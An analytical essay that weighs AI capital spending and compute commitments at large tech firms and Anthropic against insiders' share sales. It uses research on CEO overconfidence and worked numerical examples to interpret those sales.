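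A chief executive who correctly predicted returns 20% better than other people expected would also want to spend $144 billion. So anyone using the choices of the executives in the study as evidence needs to know whether they were overconfident or well informed. Malmendier and Tate compared what late exercisers earned with what they would have earned by exercising in the fifth year and buying an index fund. Waiting beat the index only 46% of the time. Executives who had waited once also tended to do it again, which looks more like temperament than repeated good information. The link between cash and investment was just as strong among late exercisers who had lost money by waiting.

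They also considered other explanations. An executive who was just more tolerant of risk should be more willing to let the company borrow, which would make its investment depend less on cash. A wish to delay tax could explain exercising options late, but not buying more shares.

The case for overconfidence is good but not complete. Returns from holding on to options varied so widely that the average could hide a fair number of executives who did have private information. The measure of overconfidence is also rough. Malmendier and Tate (2015), in *Behavioral CEOs*, rebuilt it from two newer data sources. Both versions classed about 40% of chief executives as overconfident, but the correlation between them was only 0.56. They also warned that some other researchers' versions can confuse confidence with a rising share price, because options become more valuable when the shares go up. Malmendier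 and Tate (2005), in *Does Overconfidence Affect Corporate Investment?*, tried a measure based on how the press portrayed each chief executive instead of on personal holdings.

Jensen Huang kept nearly all his Nvidia shares for decades, which is close to what the study treats as overconfidence, and so far his decision has turned out very well. But people write about Huang because Nvidia succeeded, and founders who held on just as tightly at companies that failed get much less attention.

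If the same temperament leads a chief executive to keep his shares and to build data centers, the two acts are partly redundant as evidence. An outsider learns less from them than from two people who reached the same view separately.

### What the companies are spending

Judging by its accounts, Amazon spent about $78 billion on property and equipment in 2024 and $128 billion in 2025, after subtracting proceeds from asset sales and incentives. It expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, which includes spending on robots and satellites as well as data centers (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

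*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks capital spending at all four companies. They spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, which is 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion. The table's 2025 figures are calculated from growth rates, and Microsoft's figures for both quarters by subtracting the other three companies' spending from the totals.

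| Company | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 | 2026 forecast, early in the year | 2026 forecast, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $36 billion | $79 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $24 billion | $51 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $35 billion | About $45 billion | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
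| Meta | $19 billion | $35 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| All four | $114 billion | $210 billion | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October forecast for capital spending was $5 billion lower than its July forecast, but only because suppliers were delivering capacity late. A cut in spending, like a rise in insider sales, can happen without any loss of confidence in AI.

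The companies are also running short of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the latest quarter. How they raise money is therefore more informative about their managers' beliefs. In the older data, overconfident chief executives were more likely than others to borrow instead of issuing shares. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to fund investment, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). If Meta pays for data centers with many new shares, its managers probably don't think those shares are greatly undervalued. But Meta has only announced the plan so far, and the plan also protects Mark Zuckerberg's voting control.

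Capital spending leaves out money that companies have promised but not yet spent. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its capital spending for the year, and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations.

Anthropic builds little itself and mostly rents computing power. Estimates of what it has promised to pay vary:

- EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its total from the November 10 version of the prospectus and includes leases.
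- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion in the October version.
- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a lower figure from the same October filing, probably because it covers fewer contracts.
- Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts only the minimum that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

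Some contracts are much easier to leave than others. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes a deal in which Anthropic rents SpaceX's data centers for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to paying less than $4 billion at any time.

Even so, Anthropic's managers must expect fast growth. The company has to pay $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter level of $16.8 billion. From then until the end of 2030, its obligations average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which would cover a bad year but not several. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

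The headline of Chang's article on OpenAI's planned listing gives a figure of $665 billion, but that alone doesn't show how much OpenAI would still owe if demand were lower than expected.

### Amazon's insiders

Jeff Bezos's sales make up most of any total of insider sales at Amazon. He took in $5.7 billion from selling stock in 2025, more than any other insider at any company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bezos, Catz, Dell Cash Out Billions as 2025’s Top Inside Sellers* (2026). But he stepped down as chief executive in 2021 and is now executive chair. Andy Jassy runs the company and presents its spending plans to investors, so Bezos's trades are weak evidence of what the people carrying out those plans believe.

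The next table compares Bezos's share sales with Amazon's spending. The 2024 share count is estimated from his proceeds. The percentages rely on a filing copied by opi-insider (2025), which shows he owned 890 million shares in July 2025.

| Period | Shares sold | Proceeds | Share of his holding | Amazon's capital spending that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Roughly 75 million | $13.4 billion | About 8% | $78 billion |
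| 2025 | 25 million | $5.7 billion | About 3% | $128 billion |
| August 2026 | About 15 million | $4.1 billion | 1.7% | $220 billion (forecast) |

Jeff Bezos had sold no Amazon shares since 2021 when he sold 24 million in four trading days in February 2024, according to Owram and Edgerton (2024). He had just moved from Washington state, which taxed large capital gains at 7%, to Florida, which doesn't tax them. The move saved him around $900 million in tax on $13.4 billion of shares that had cost him almost nothing. That saving explains the timing better than a sudden loss of faith in Amazon does.

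Since then Bezos has sold less while Amazon has spent more. *Jeff Bezos to sell up to $4.75bn in Amazon stock* (The Irish Times, 2025) reported that in May 2025 he planned to sell up to 25 million shares over the following year. He finished those sales before the end of December. Quartz (2026) reports that in November 2025 he adopted the plan for his August 2026 sale. He would need four more sales of that size in 2026 to match the number of shares he sold in 2024.

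Other Amazon insiders trade in much smaller amounts than Bezos, so an investor who wants to know what they think has to look at their sales separately from his. Jonathan Rubinstein, a director, sold 3,706 shares for about $1 million in April 2026 under a preset plan, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Jonathan Rubinstein* (2026). That was 4.7% of his holding, a larger fraction than Bezos sold in August, but it would barely change a dollar total that included Bezos. If Jassy and his managers had sold $20 million of shares in 2025, their sales would have equaled less than 0.5% of Bezos's.

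### Company by company

The table puts spending next to personal choices. The growth rates compare the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Company | Spending | Insiders' net sales as a share of holdings | Purchases by insiders | Employee take-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Up 118% | Bezos: about 3% in 2025, 1.7% in August 2026. Rubinstein: 4.7% in April 2026 | – | No tender offers, since staff can sell on the exchange |
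| Alphabet | Up 114% | Well under 0.5%, year to July 2026 | None, year to July 2026 | As at Amazon |
| Microsoft | Up about 30% | – | – | As at Amazon |
| Meta | Up 80% | Well under 0.5%, year to July 2026 | None, year to July 2026 | As at Amazon |
| Nvidia | Supplies chips to the others | About 1%, year to July 2026. Stevens: 13% in autumn 2026 | None, year to July 2026 | As at Amazon |
| Anthropic | $901 billion promised | 1.4% for each founder, at the listing | $5 million by one director | Less than the $5–6 billion that investors wanted, spring 2026 |
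| OpenAI | $665 billion, by one headline | No Form 4 filings, because the company is private | – | 64% of the limit in October 2025, unknown in August 2026 |

At Alphabet and Meta, insiders' trades hardly conflict with capital spending. The insiders bought no shares, by The Motley Fool's count, but they sold only a tiny fraction of their shares while the companies' capital spending roughly doubled. Anthropic's founders and staff also kept most of their shares while the company promised to pay for more computing power, although a lock-up now limits the founders' ability to sell.

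### When only the price has changed

When an insider sells shares under a preset plan, a rising share price can make her selling appear to keep pace with her company's spending. Suppose an executive owns 4 million shares, worth $50 each, and adopts plans to sell 40,000 a year. If the price triples over the next two years, a year's sales at the new price bring in $6 million instead of $2 million, even though she sells the same number of shares.

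| Year | Shares sold | Price | Proceeds | Fraction of her holding sold | Value of the shares she keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40,000 | $50 | $2.0 million | 1.0% | $198 million |
| 2 | 40,000 | $90 | $3.6 million | 1.0% | $353 million |
| 3 | 40,000 | $150 | $6.0 million | 1.0% | $582 million |

She has sold the same number of shares every year and has far more money at stake than when she started, although a reporter could truthfully write that her sales had tripled in dollar terms.

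She may even be more willing to hold the stock than before. Suppose she also began with $100 million in other investments, so that her shares were two-thirds of her wealth. After the price tripled, they would be about 86% of it. To get back to two-thirds, she would have to sell about $133 million of stock, or 22% of her shares, but she sold 1%. An executive who sells only a small, fixed number of shares during a boom is letting the stock become a larger part of her wealth.

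In the 15 years after Amazon listed its shares in 1997, Bezos sold about a fifth of the company for roughly $2 billion, according to Fortune (2020). Then in one week of 2020 he sold 0.2% of it for $1.8 billion. The two amounts are nearly equal in dollars, but he gave up about a hundred times as much of the company in the earlier sales.

Huang's preset sales at Nvidia are a milder example, since he sold 0.7% of his holding in both 2024 and 2025 but received much more money in 2025. OpenAI employees sold about $7 billion of shares in August 2026, up from $6.6 billion the previous October, but the share price had risen about 45%, so they sold roughly a quarter fewer shares.

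Capital spending needs the same adjustment. If chips become more expensive, a company can spend more without getting any more computing power.

Mark Stevens sold about seven times as many Nvidia shares in the autumn of 2026 as he had the previous December, while the price had risen by only about a quarter. During that time Nvidia's biggest customers were raising their capital spending forecasts. But Stevens is a director of Nvidia, and the managers who raised those forecasts work for its customers. The divergence would be much more striking if the same person were pushing up a company's AI spending and choosing to sell more of its shares, but none of these cases provides clear evidence of that.

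### Different beliefs

One explanation for such divergences is that building and selling depend on different beliefs. Alphabet put about 65% of its recent technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years, and the rest into data centers, which last 7 to 40 years. Its managers therefore need demand to hold up for years. Insiders can sell shares based only on their view of today's price, or because they want cash, and in the research on Form 4 filings their advantage stopped growing after about six months.

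Finding out what sellers did with the money would be the best test of this explanation. If Stevens had put his $947 million into other AI companies, he would have been doubting Nvidia's price rather than AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner has taken roughly that position, since he expects both superintelligence and a weaker Nvidia. If Stevens had bought Treasury bills, outsiders still couldn't tell whether he doubted AI or just wanted less risk. Sellers don't have to report on Form 4 how they use the proceeds, so the evidence would have to come from them directly or from their other filings.

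### Different people pay

Based on its reported profit per share, Amazon has about 11 billion shares, so Bezos owns roughly 8% of the company. If Amazon wasted $50 billion on data centers, he would bear about $4 billion of the loss, roughly what he raised in August 2026. Rubinstein would bear about $340,000. Managers with small holdings can spend heavily on construction while being careful with their own money, because other people would bear most of the loss.

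It is also hard to say who is paying when companies fund their own customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, that Amazon had since invested another $5 billion and could add up to $20 billion more, and that Anthropic had promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services. Amazon's decision to build data centers and Anthropic's decision to rent them are therefore not independent signs of confidence. If Anthropic lost its customers and couldn't pay Amazon, Amazon would be left with empty data centers and a much less valuable stake.

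If this explanation were the main one, spending should have grown fastest where the person in charge owns least. Over the past year, it did not do so consistently. Spending rose by 80% at Meta, where Zuckerberg runs the company and owns a large part of it, and by only about 30% at Microsoft, which has a hired chief executive. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, because Amazon and Alphabet also have hired chief executives and their spending grew fastest of all. Founders may also build too much because they are overconfident, as Malmendier and Tate's work suggests, or because they enjoy it. A better test would follow one company before and after its managers' stakes changed sharply, for instance when a founder handed over to a hired successor.

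### A price that already includes the optimism

A manager can also have good reason to build data centers and sell her shares at the same time. Suppose she expects $100 billion of data centers to bring in $130 billion, but investors expect $150 billion and the share price reflects that. She should build, because she expects the company to gain $30 billion, and she has a reason to sell, because she thinks investors are overvaluing the company by $20 billion. If investors expected only $110 billion, she should build the same data centers but buy shares. The spending is the same in both cases, so only her trades would show whether she thinks investors expect too much or too little.

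Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that insiders will sell less, or even buy, when the share price falls but the company keeps its spending plans. The autumn of 2026 offers a fair test. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it reported its results on October 29, partly because investors worried about how much cash it was using. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) shows that its yearly purchases of property and equipment had risen by $94.8 billion, mainly for AI. Alphabet's shares had also dropped after its results that week. Neither company cut its forecast, and both expect to spend more in 2027.

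Managers who thought investors were underrating these plans had a good opportunity to buy shares in the usual trading window after results. A few large purchases with their own money would be strong evidence that they believed in the spending. Not buying would be weaker evidence of doubt, because most managers already receive much of their pay in stock.

New trading plans may be more useful evidence than purchases, because insiders adopt them more often. Outsiders could compare the dates of new and cancelled plans with companies' quarterly spending forecasts. If executives adopted larger selling plans after the share price rose and cancelled them after it fell, while their companies' forecasts kept going up, the price would probably be driving their sales. An executive with an oversized holding might behave the same way just to control her risk, so the most useful cases would be executives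 with most of their wealth outside the company. They have little need to diversify, so if they sold heavily after a rise, they probably thought the shares were overpriced.
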